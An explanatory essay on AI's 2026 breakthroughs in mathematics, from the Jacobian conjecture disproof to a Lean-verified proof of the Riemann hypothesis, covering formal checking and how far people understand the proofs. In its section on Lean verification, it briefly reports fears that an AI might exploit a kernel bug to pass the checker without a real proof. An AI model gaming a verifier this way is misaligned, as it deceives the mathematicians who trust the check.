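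Every resolution also adds one to the count, whether it is Alpöge's map, which has 16 terms and fits in a post on X, or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which ended a search of more than 160 years. The Jacobian conjecture is hard to classify as fully resolved, since its two-variable case remains open.

Other rankings have different weaknesses. Epoch AI asked mathematicians, chiefly an editorial board, to sort the problems in *FrontierMath: Open Problems* by significance (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). Experts can recognise an important problem that few people discuss, but they may disagree, and they can judge far fewer problems than a computer can count. Leech and colleagues cite a list of the top 500 open problems, as ranked by AI systems. The October release, from a single company, includes apparent proofs for 90 of them (18%), so the impression of a sudden change doesn't depend on djbinder's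 choice of ranking.

AI solved a third of the most famous problems in six months, but this does not show that it can solve a third of all open problems. Famous problems attract repeated attempts from several companies, each with a strong interest in announcing a solution. OpenAI's 9% success rate on its 4,000 problems is probably a better guide to how likely a single attempt is to succeed, though even those were problems that somebody thought worth giving to a model.

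### Which July judgements lasted

Buzzard's statement about 150-page proofs fairly described the AI results that were public by 21 July. It would have been wrong by October as a forecast for the next year, but he didn't say how long the limit would last, and he told Roytburg that the Jacobian result showed the potential for a "supermathematician". People outside the AI companies also had incomplete evidence at the time, since OpenAI didn't publish the results of a more capable internal model until eleven days later.

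Blumberg's statement that he had not changed his mind is harder to fault, because it was about his own expectations. If he already expected AI to find objects like Alpöge's map, he had no reason to revise that view. The map alone was also weak evidence that a model could write long proofs. His further claim, that the example tells us essentially nothing, proved wrong as a statement about mathematics within days, when people explained the map through factoring and tangent lines and used the explanations to build new counterexamples.

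Litt doubted that the disproof would generate new mathematics. It has generated more than he seems to have expected, including a general theorem about when certain spaces are ordinary space. But most of the resulting papers are about the counterexample itself, its variants or closely related conjectures, and none has yet affected distant parts of mathematics, so he was partly right. He also forecast many more such results, and was right within the week. By autumn his forecast was too modest, because most of the new results were proofs rather than counterexamples. Commenting on the unit distance result in May, the mathematician Thomas Bloom expected similar successes in many other areas over the coming "months and years". Alberto considered that prediction fulfilled by 10 July.

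The Schneier on Security essay declined to say whether AI would become capable of more original mathematics in months, years or decades, but guessed "sooner rather than later". Greg Burnham of Epoch AI told Understanding AI that mathematicians often "comment on current capabilities without trying to understand the trajectory". The Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman, who was about to join OpenAI's safety team, predicted on 24 July that AI would "very shortly" become robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do. For solving well-posed problems, his forecast came closer to the events of the autumn than any of the more cautious assessments.

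Even people who expected rapid progress underestimated it. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, less than six weeks after Brown said the company's attempts at such problems had failed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes how sudden this felt to many mathematicians, even after a summer of weekly announcements. Alberto, writing in August about the month in which AI "conquered" mathematics, expected a later version of Astra to solve the Riemann hypothesis in 2027, but Alpöge and an internal version of Claude proved it on 20 November 2026.

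## Errors, new ideas and the choice of questions

On 3 August 2026 the Indian Express published "When machines do math: An expert explains the promise & limits of AI", which starts from Alpöge's counterexample. The article argues that large language models explore well within existing mathematical frameworks, but can state falsehoods convincingly and may struggle to create new concepts. Two summaries for people preparing for India's civil service exams, Vision IAS's *When machines do math* (2026) and SuperKalam's *When machines do math*, set out its reasoning and historical examples.

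### The argument in the Indian Express

The warning about falsehoods is based on how language models produce text. SuperKalam's summary calls them "engines of probability", which give the most probable answer rather than a certified truth. The article traces the idea to George Boole, who turned logic into algebra in the nineteenth century. If x is 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, then "not x" is 1 − x and "x and y" is xy. The contradiction "x and not x" becomes x(1 − x), which is always 0, or false. Computer circuits use this algebra, which never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Boole also wrote about probability, where a likely conclusion can still be wrong, and the article connects language models with this part of his work.

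Language models also build on the work of the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. In 1913 he found that about 43% of the first 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* were vowels. The figure was only about 13% for letters that followed a vowel, and about 66% for those that followed a consonant. A reader can therefore guess fairly well whether the next letter is a vowel without knowing what the poem means. Modern models make much better guesses from much more text, using a 2017 design called the transformer, which can weigh all the earlier words in a passage. But they can still produce plausible text that is false, which is called a hallucination.

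The article also compares the Jacobian conjecture with other famous conjectures. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for about 350 years, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open in August. The closest parallel to Alpöge's map is the 1959 disproof of Euler's conjecture on orthogonal Latin squares by R. C. Bose, S. S. Shrikhande and E. T. Parker.

Euler had asked in 1782 about arranging officers of different regiments and ranks in a square, so that every row and every column contains each regiment once and each rank once. No two officers may share both regiment and rank. With regiments A, B and C and ranks 1, 2 and 3, this works:

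A1 B2 C3

B3 C1 A2

C2 A3 B1

Euler could build such squares for every odd size and every multiple of four. He failed for size six and conjectured that none exists for sizes 6, 10, 14 and so on. Gaston Tarry confirmed the conjecture for size six in 1901 by working through the cases. But Bose and Shrikhande later constructed a square of size 22, Parker constructed one of size 10, and the three then proved that squares exist for every other size Euler had ruled out above six. Anyone can check Parker's square by going through its hundred cells, much as anyone can check Alpöge's map.

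### How often a model is wrong, and whether anyone notices

It is accurate to describe language models as engines of probability, but only testing can show how often they are wrong. The Star (2024) made the same objection to language models two years earlier, writing that "Likelihood is not accuracy" and quoting the computer scientist Kristian Hammond of Northwestern University, who said chatbots have difficulty with maths because "they were never designed to do it". A year later, language models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A system that picks words by probability can make errors, but it can also be right almost every time if its training has made the right words very probable.

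AI models still made errors in July 2026. Claude told Cook that the premise of his question was wrong because nobody had found a counterexample, and asked whether he had a source. It probably made this mistake because its training data ended before Alpöge's post and it did not look the question up. Cook noticed the mistake immediately because he already knew about the post, but the answer's tone would have given someone who didn't know about it no reason for doubt. Within two days, Anthropic's models had produced both a correct disproof and a confident denial that one existed. Readers needed another source to check the denial, although they could test the formula themselves.

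Kevin Buzzard gave Roytburg a small example of catching an error without redoing the work. If someone tells him that 131 times 137 is four million, he knows it's wrong because two odd numbers can't have an even product. This check is quick, but it wouldn't rule out 17,949, and the correct answer is 17,947. Most checks in mathematics, including a referee's reading of a long proof, also catch some errors and miss others.

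The quality of the check can matter as much as the quality of the model. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems, proves 100 of them and gives false proofs of the other 900. Referees who accept every correct proof and 5% of the false ones will accept 145 proofs, of which 45, nearly a third, are false. With a stricter check that accepts only one false proof in a thousand, about one of the 101 accepted proofs will be false, even though the model is no more reliable. Keeping the original referees and using a model that is right nine times in ten would have a similar effect, with 5 false proofs among the 905 accepted.

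AI developers have built systems around this fact. In May, according to Ajmal IAS Academy, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine open Erdős problems and 44 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, for a few hundred dollars per proof. A language model proposes steps and the proof assistant Lean checks them, so hallucinated steps waste computing time but don't end up in the finished proof. By November this kind of checking had become necessary because many AI proofs were too big for people to digest, according to The Economist's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026). Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and a Navier–Stokes problem depend on software checks.

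A weak point of formal checking is the translation of the question into formal language. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. The ordinary rule that a − b + b equals a is therefore false for Lean's natural numbers, because 2 − 3 + 3 is 3. If a person translates a conjecture carelessly, a model can return a valid disproof of a statement nobody meant, so people still have to read the formal statement themselves. A news digest hosted at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, KIT (2026), mentions a recent demonstration of the limits of such checking in its item on Axiom Math's AI system, which formally verified the proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. That theorem sharpens Yitang Zhang's, where the bound was 70 million.

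In the prime-gap case, AI was checking mathematics written by people, which often needs checking. Kernel's *Fixing Mathematics, one Theorem at a Time* (2025), from the Indian Institute of Science, describes most published maths papers as "riddled with small inaccuracies" and says that most mathematicians know this. Mathematicians also make large errors. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but a referee's questions exposed a gap that took him about a year and Richard Taylor's help to get round. A fair assessment would therefore compare a model's false proofs with those of people working on equally difficult problems.

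The success rates that AI companies publish don't allow this comparison. OpenAI's model obtained results on about 9% of the 4,000 problems behind the October release, but the other 91% can include both false proofs and admissions of failure. An admission wastes only computing time, while a false proof also wastes the reader's time and, if it is convincing, can mislead people who build on it. For a mathematician without a formal checker, the ratio of false proofs to admissions probably matters more than the success rate.

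The Indian Express was therefore right to warn readers about hallucination, but the Jacobian disproof is a poor example of the danger because the formula was so easy to check. The warning applies fully to long proofs written in prose, and to statements about history or the literature, like the one Claude made to Cook.

### New objects and new concepts

Alpöge's map is a new object, whereas a new concept also allows people to ask questions they couldn't have stated before. Around 1830, for example, Évariste Galois studied which rearrangements of an equation's roots preserve the algebraic relations among them. His idea of a group of rearrangements explained why there is a general formula for the roots of equations of degree four but none for degree five. Later mathematicians and physicists used groups to classify crystals and describe particles, problems unrelated to the one Galois had studied.

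The counterexample does not seem to have needed a concept of that kind. In July, mathematicians explained it with nineteenth-century tools combined in a new way. Fable may have found the map another way, but these tools were enough. On this evidence the result fits the Indian Express's description of AI as good at exploring within existing frameworks.

Bose and Shrikhande also worked within an existing framework when they disproved Euler's conjecture. They built their squares from block designs, which statisticians had developed for planning experiments. Nobody had tried using the designs this way, and the article still counts the disproof among the landmarks. Anyone who considers Alpöge's result minor because it works within a framework would have to say the same of this disproof.

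Fermat's Last Theorem is a better example of what the article suggested AI might lack. Wiles's proof depends on elliptic curves, modular forms and a link between them that mathematicians first proposed in the 1950s. None of this theory existed in Fermat's time. But many people built it over generations, and nobody could have recognised its importance for Fermat's problem within four months of its first appearance. Galois's work appeared in print only in 1846, fourteen years after his death. It is too early to know whether any idea in the AI proofs of 2026 will prove similarly important.

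Some commentators thought no ideas were involved. In IBM's *AI cracked the conjecture. Humans called the play*, Olivia Buzek, who works on AI at the company, says that people could have solved the problem and that "the model tried more things". A blind search can't have succeeded just by trying more things, and choosing a family of maps small enough to search is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by having an idea. In Monash Lens, Melissa Lee concludes more carefully that AI may be as valuable for discovering unexpected objects as for constructing proofs.

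In the work on fluid equations, the new idea more clearly came from people. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a viscous fluid such as water moves, and the Clay Mathematics Institute's problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, or "blow up", after a finite time. According to Scientific American, most experts leave out the term for an outside force on the fluid because they assumed that it made no difference to a blowup. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realised that this term might be enough to cause a blowup by itself. Tristan Buckmaster took up their approach about a year before the article appeared, working with Alpöge and using Anthropic's models to go through the mathematical possibilities. Progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they used the approach to prove a blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

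There the people supplied the insight and the models helped to carry it out. Adam Frank (2026) generalises from cases like this in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*. Discussing OpenAI's results on fluids and its October release, he stresses that people gave the machines both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. That is true, but human mathematicians start the same way. Wiles received both his problem and most of the theory he used from others.

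The October release contains evidence on the other side. Its paper on the zeta function proves a new sieve, and two other solutions apply a technique of Roman Sauer's to problems he considered far apart. A new sieve is closer to a new concept than a formula is, because other people can use it on other problems. It is harder to judge whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains anything comparable until people have absorbed it.

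Past predictions about AI's originality are a reason for caution. *Artificial intelligence can't rival human imagination yet* (Sengupta, August 2025) reported assurances from leading mathematicians, including the Fields medalist Manjul Bhargava, that AI was nowhere close to the scientific breakthroughs people are capable of. The unit distance and Jacobian disproofs came within eleven months of that article. The Indian Express makes the more modest claim that AI "may struggle" with new concepts, and SuperKalam's version calls the matter an open question. Four months later it is still open, but AI can solve a much larger range of problems without an obviously new concept than most people expected.

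### Who chose the problem

Akhil Mathew asked about the Jacobian conjecture, and Alpöge put it to Fable. Smale had long before listed the problem as important, in a list that *New Scientist*, as quoted by Human Progress, calls "influential". As far as the public record shows, Fable therefore had no part in deciding that the question was worth asking.

Ambhi Ganesan of IBM went further and attributed the disproof to a person who knew how to steer the model. He may be right, but Alpöge has published no prompts, so Ganesan is guessing how much Alpöge steered it. IBM also sells AI consulting, so it has an interest in people believing that results depend on expert guidance. The record supports only the narrower claim that people picked the problem.

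Picking this problem did not take unusual judgement, however. It was famous and short to state, and specialists already suspected that it was false in three or more variables. A model asked to choose a promising target from published lists of open problems could reasonably have chosen it too. The episode is therefore only weak evidence that choosing problems requires a person, and it provides no evidence about who can pose a good question that isn't yet on any list.

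Buzzard told Roytburg that people had tried to get machines to pose questions and that the machines were "abysmal" at it. Their questions, he said, were "either boring or obviously true or obviously false". He thought that "taste", knowing what to ask, might keep people involved in mathematics after machines had taken over calculating and reasoning. He also pointed out that the Riemann hypothesis and Keller's problem are named after the people who posed them, not whoever settles them.

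The argument from names is the weaker part, because naming is too haphazard to show that asking a question is harder than answering it. Ludwig Kraus stated the Jacobian conjecture 55 years before Keller, but hardly anyone names it after him. Louis Mordell posed the Mordell conjecture in 1922, and it became Faltings's theorem after Gerd Faltings proved it in 1983.

Buzzard's description of the questions is more useful, because computers can now remove two of his three kinds of bad question. For example, the statement that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards holds up to n = 39, but a computer quickly finds that n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A prover can also remove obviously true statements, such as the statement that n² + n is always even, so those that remain after both tests are at least not obvious.

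A question can be hard and still be boring. Mathematicians have long asked whether there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. If one replaces 2 with 1,234, the question seems about as hard, but hardly anyone would think of asking it. Developers can train a model on thousands of correct and incorrect proofs, using a proof assistant to check which are correct. No program can check whether a question is interesting, so for questions they would have to rely on people's opinions or on a substitute, such as how often other mathematicians take a question up. This is a good reason to expect AI to improve more slowly at asking interesting questions than at proving theorems, though it doesn't show that AI can't learn to ask them.

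### Conjectures from machines

Programs were producing conjectures well before Fable. The Ramanujan Machine, as MobyGeek's *The Machine That Is Named After The Famous Indian Mathematician Ramanujan* explains, proposes formulas for constants such as e and π by matching numerical values. One of its formulas is

e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …))).

Stopping at the 7 gives about 3.7845 on the right-hand side, compared with about 3.7844 on the left. The researchers compared hundreds of digits before proposing a formula, so a coincidence was very unlikely, but each formula remained a conjecture until somebody proved it. These formulas are neither obviously true nor obviously false, so they are better than Buzzard's description suggests. But the researchers had chosen the template for the formulas in advance, and the program filled it in.

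AI was used differently when Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney worked with DeepMind on the combinatorial invariance conjecture, another problem chosen by people. The conjecture is that a certain graph contains enough information to determine a certain polynomial. According to the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute, the team trained a neural network to predict the polynomial from the graph, and its predictions were impressively accurate. This suggested that the graph did contain the information and encouraged people to look for a rule for getting the polynomial from it.

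SuperKalam made a stronger claim in a February 2026 news summary, which said that AI was producing novel conjectures in topology and geometry and finding connections between fields that experts had missed. The summary is a short exam-preparation note, so it is weak evidence. If the claim is accurate, Buzzard's "abysmal" was already too harsh when he said it.

Choosing among known problems has become less important because a model can attempt so many of them. A mathematician may have time for only a few dozen serious problems in a career and has to pick them well, but a company can give a model every problem on a list and see which ones it solves, which is roughly what OpenAI did with its 4,000. There are still plenty of old questions to try. The six-sphere problem, which Alpöge took up in August, goes back to 1947, when Heinz Hopf asked which spheres have a complex structure, Quanta Magazine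 reports. But somebody still has to write the lists. Live Science points out that chess and Go are finite, while the supply of problems in mathematics is unlimited. The rules of chess also fix the goal, so a chess program never has to choose one.

Every 2026 AI result in the table of main results answered a question that people had posed. This gives Buzzard some support, but less than it seems, because companies choose famous problems whose solutions will make news, and a model that posed and answered a good question of its own would get little attention. Writing a long proof also requires deciding which auxiliary statements are worth trying to prove, and a model that can write a 199-page proof must be fairly good at this. However, an auxiliary statement is useful if it helps to prove the theorem, and there is no such clear test for a new research question.

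The AI researcher Christian Szegedy expects the difference to disappear. In a forecast quoted in the mailing-list message *AI in mathematics*, he predicted that AI would take over the puzzle-solving part of mathematics within two years and the rest, including conjecturing and theory building, by the end of the decade. The autumn's results fit the first half of the forecast well, but they don't test the second half, because solving a problem somebody else has stated is what he means by puzzle-solving.

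Tao gave a good example of the disputed skill, choosing questions, after the Jacobian disproof. He could already explain why the map works when he pointed out that he had no satisfactory geometric reason why only one kind of slice would work. Nobody needed the answer to settle the conjecture, but the question led to van Dobben de Bruyn's general theorem.

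## Proofs that people have not yet understood

Mathematicians explained the Jacobian map within two days. When Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, nobody, including him, could explain all of it, although computers had checked every step by the next day. *Fortune*'s July remark about places where the human mind can't follow fits this proof much better than it fits the map.

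People can understand a result to different degrees. They may know that it is true, follow each step of its proof, or grasp the idea well enough to use it on another problem.

### Truth, steps and ideas

A short proof by Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is easy to follow but hard to learn from. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, the number theorist and Fields medalist Akshay Venkatesh compares it with his own solution to the same problem. The problem asks for all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stops changing once n is large enough. The only answer is a = b = 1.

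AlphaProof's solution uses remainders on division by ab + 1. If a = 2 and b = 3, for example, then ab + 1 = 7. At n = 5 the two numbers are 35 and 245, which are both multiples of 7. At n = 6 they are 67 and 731, and neither is. The remainders repeat every six steps, so the greatest common divisor keeps switching between being a multiple of 7 and not being one, and it never becomes constant. A similar argument works for every pair except a = b = 1.

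This proof doesn't explain why anyone would think of ab + 1. "Who knows why?" Venkatesh asks. He began with remainders on division by a prime number p, as number theorists usually do, because most school algebra still works with these remainders. That led him to suspect trouble when p divides ab + 1, and he then finished the proof. His route explains where ab + 1 comes from, so a reader could try the same approach on other problems.

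Venkatesh suggests that number theorists favour primes partly because human memory is limited. The habit of working with primes applies to many problems and reuses arithmetic that people learned as children. A machine has different limits, so it may have no reason to build a proof from ideas that people find easy to hold in mind.

Sometimes people can't easily follow even the steps. Venkatesh's example is a program called OTTER, which proved that a single equation is enough to define a group:

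x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u.

Anyone can check that every group satisfies this equation, because the left side cancels to u. The program's proof of the converse is about thirty lines long, and Venkatesh challenges readers to work out how each of the first lines leads to the next. Breaking the lines into smaller steps makes the proof unmanageably long.

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes William Thurston, a Fields medalist who worked on geometry: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." David Bessis, a former research mathematician, gives one of his best theorems as an example. It was easy to prove, and the hard part was finding the definitions that made it easy to state. Kevin Buzzard's test, whether someone could regenerate a result from its idea, is a practical version of Thurston's view.

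Other mathematicians have different priorities. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on how densely spheres can be stacked, writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that he most values the consistency of mathematics and its reliability as a support for science. Someone who agrees with him has good reason to welcome a checked proof even if nobody understands it.

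### Claude's attempt in August

Anthropic first published an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August, when it reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a related result. The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had already proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%.

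According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 other copies of itself vet its approaches. The people involved did little more than encourage it. Afterwards, two mathematicians at Anthropic studied and validated Claude's paper and wrote a concise note for experts. Claude also produced a formal proof, so specialists had both a machine check and a readable argument.

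The number theorist James Maynard told the magazine that there was "no pathway" from any of these approaches to the full hypothesis. Even 100% would not prove it, because an infinite collection can contain exceptions that do not lower the percentage. Only 1,000 of the first million whole numbers are perfect squares, and the share falls towards zero as one counts further. In this sense, non-squares make up 100% of whole numbers, even though there are infinitely many squares.

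Maynard was talking about the approaches Claude had tried by August. The November proof came from a different method, so it doesn't show that he was wrong. But the failure of those approaches was a poor guide to how soon the problem would be solved.

### The proof of 20 November

Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note on his website and released the proof itself only as Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the archive contains 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and some 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The archive has almost no commentary to guide a reader.

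The note describes the argument only in fragments. The argument starts from a method that Sergei Stepanov used to bound the number of solutions to certain equations in modular arithmetic. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, and a zero of multiplicity 20, where a factor such as (x − 3) appears twenty times, counts as twenty of them. So if one can build a polynomial of that degree with a zero of multiplicity 20 at every solution of an equation, the equation has at most 50 solutions.

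This does not carry over easily to the ordinary whole numbers. Mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating, since (x − 3)² and its derivative are both zero at 3, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. The number of lifts grows like the square root of the length of the sum over primes, so a sum up to a million would need on the order of a thousand.

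Specialists can use this outline to see which known methods to compare the proof with. Nobody could regenerate the proof from it, so it doesn't pass Buzzard's test.

Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* (Kanjilal, 2026) reports his remark that Claude had left him behind near the end. He and Claude had also drafted a prose version, which he chose not to publish. It ran past 250,000 pages, which would take 68 years to read at ten pages a day.

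Alpöge did help direct the work, however. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a round-up of the first reactions, cites Quanta Magazine, which contrasts the months Alpöge spent repeatedly giving Claude expert guidance with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. Alpöge can explain why he tried some of the ideas, but not yet how the whole proof fits together.

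### What Lean's check guarantees

Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published on 12 November, eight days before the announcement, Buzzard gave four questions to ask about any such check. Does the formal statement mean what people think it means? Does the code compile? Does the code prove that statement? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

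Only a person can answer the question about meaning. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the formal statement, which is very short. If the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so −2(n + 1) takes the values −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are exactly the trivial zeros. The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes 1 to keep the arbitrary value there from affecting it. Leaving out an exclusion like this can make a statement false. Buzzard gives the example of a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it doesn't exclude 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

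The statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which experts review. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* sixteen months before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. They had also used the same theory to prove a classical theorem about primes, which is good evidence that the definitions are correct.

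People can't always check a statement so easily. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups. Buzzard wrote that the theorem's formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in a library written by AI, and that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He said the best evidence that the statement is right was that Axiom's code had proved it.

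For the Riemann hypothesis, Buzzard's other questions were answered quickly. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files without an error, and other software confirmed that the archive proves exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

Sutherland also listed the proof's axioms, the statements it assumes. This matters because someone could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which are roughly that equivalent statements are equal, that one can pick an element from any nonempty collection, and that one can treat equivalent objects as the same object.

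The remaining worry was a bug in Lean. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a 2026 spike in the number of bugs people found in the kernel and similar programs, as AI became good at finding them. Some people feared that an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof, though Breitner had never seen one try this unless asked to.

The usual defence against errors in a checker is to run several independent ones, since they are unlikely to all share the same mistake. Breitner had also written a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee rests on set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Con-leche accepted Alpöge's proof in just over three minutes on a large computer.

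Sutherland ran his checks with help from Claude Code, so an Anthropic product helped check an Anthropic result. This is not a serious weakness, because dozens of other people compiled the archive and obtained the same exported proof. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof and left the new ideas for mathematicians to explain.

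A proof that people can read may be much less certain. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to help find problems and had reported them.

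Lean code attached to a paper can also falsely reassure readers, because those who don't look at the code could easily assume that it states the paper's main theorem. By Buzzard's count, it doesn't for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Three papers from the October release that had no Lean code contained a sign error, and OpenAI has retracted them.

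### What people can do with a theorem they do not understand

Pagel (2026) points out in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that almost nobody doubted the Riemann hypothesis. People had already confirmed it numerically for the first 12 trillion zeros. Knowing for certain is still useful, because thousands of published results assume the hypothesis or a generalization of it.

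Alpöge's archive also proves the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe the primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37. One known consequence is a simple way to prove that a number is prime. A number n is prime if it passes a certain quick test with every base up to 2(ln n)², which means about 106,000 tests for a 100-digit number. Programmers can now rely on this method without reading the proof.

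Other results assume the hypothesis for more general functions, which the archive doesn't cover. Alpöge expects his method to extend to these functions. People can't judge whether he is right just from knowing that the theorem is true. They would have to understand the idea behind the proof.

Christina Pagel calls this the "extraction problem". The archive almost certainly contains new techniques or new connections between fields, but nobody knows where they are. Until someone finds them, mathematicians can use the theorem but not the method.

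### Who did what on Navier–Stokes

Four results from the autumn are easy to confuse because they all prove that a smooth flow can blow up. They differ in the equations, in whether an outside force acts on the fluid, and in how well people understand the proof.

| Date | Equations | Outside force | Who | Written proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Euler and two related equations | Yes | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI | Released early, while the authors were still reworking it |
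| 8 September | Navier–Stokes | Yes | OpenAI | Does not match the Lean proof |
| 20 November | Euler | No | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, with AI | Readable |
| 20 November | Navier–Stokes | No | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI | Clear strategy, unpolished details |

The September work by Alpöge and Buckmaster followed Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach, which Tao (2026) described on Mastodon. The approach is to repeatedly add small, fine ripples to an existing flow. The flow makes each ripple grow exponentially until it takes over, and then the next, finer ripple can begin. The ripples barely affect the larger flow, which makes the process easier to control. AI contributed significantly to the proof, but Buckmaster was still able to explain the main ideas to Tao by phone before Tao wrote his description.

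OpenAI's result the next day also needed outside scrutiny. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which argues that when an AI translates a written proof into Lean, a successful check may be no evidence that the written proof is correct. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem, but Lean hasn't checked the argument that people read.

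In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster removed the outside force. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they first built an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. In a simple case, the same reasoning shows that 2 has an exact square root between 1.414 and 1.415, because 1.414² is less than 2 and 1.415² is more than 2.

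Their approximate solution repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales. If each repetition took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into a finite time, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Specialists had expected a proof along these lines, so they can see how the argument works even though nobody has yet written it up properly.

In his post, Tao ranks the results of 20 November by how "digested" they are, with the Euler proof first, Navier–Stokes second and the Riemann hypothesis last. Alpöge worked on all three with AI, so using AI doesn't by itself make a proof opaque.

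### Why the Jacobian map was easier to explain

Length is the most obvious difference. Alpöge's map has 16 terms, so a reader can see the whole formula while looking for a pattern. But a proof's length in Lean is a misleading measure of how hard it is to understand. Buzzard reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines, although number theorists have understood Wiles's proof for decades.

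Much of the Riemann archive is also background theory. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the archive. Most of the rest builds tools that the argument needs, including established theories that Mathlib lacked. At 6.6% of 17 million lines, the final argument is still more than a million lines long.

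How easily people can understand a proof probably depends more on familiar structure than on length. Once Jiang and Tao had recognised the factoring of cubics in the Jacobian map, hundreds of apparent coincidences followed from one idea. Tao's first impression of the Riemann proof was that it uses the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and symmetry. A reader would need to understand many difficult theories at once, and no single idea yet connects them.

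The proof uses theories that people invented, so specialists in theta lifts can start with the part they know. Venkatesh thinks a machine could develop its own concepts, suited to its own memory. In a proof built on those concepts, even specialists would have no familiar place to start.

The number of people who can help explain a proof also depends on how much knowledge it requires. Anyone comfortable with undergraduate algebra could try to explain the Jacobian map, and at least five mathematicians posted about it within four days. According to Jay, over a hundred people worked on checking and shrinking the Riemann archive, but running a checker requires much less knowledge than explaining a chain of theta lifts. In the October release, mathematicians received 722 papers in one day, and the few experts on each problem could not all drop their own work to read them.

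### Efforts to digest the long proofs

Volunteers first tried to shorten the Riemann archive by deleting code that the final theorems didn't use. Jay reports that this could remove at most about 8% of the archive, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The theorems used the rest, so making the archive much shorter required rewriting it.

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic did so with Claude. On 25 November, five days after the announcement, they released a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud computer, but an ordinary machine can compile the new version in an hour or two. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compact edition proves the same five theorems and passed all the checks.

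Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, based on the original's ratio of lines to pages. That estimate is probably too low, because compact code fits more into each line. The readable edition is four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest version of the proof is not the clearest.

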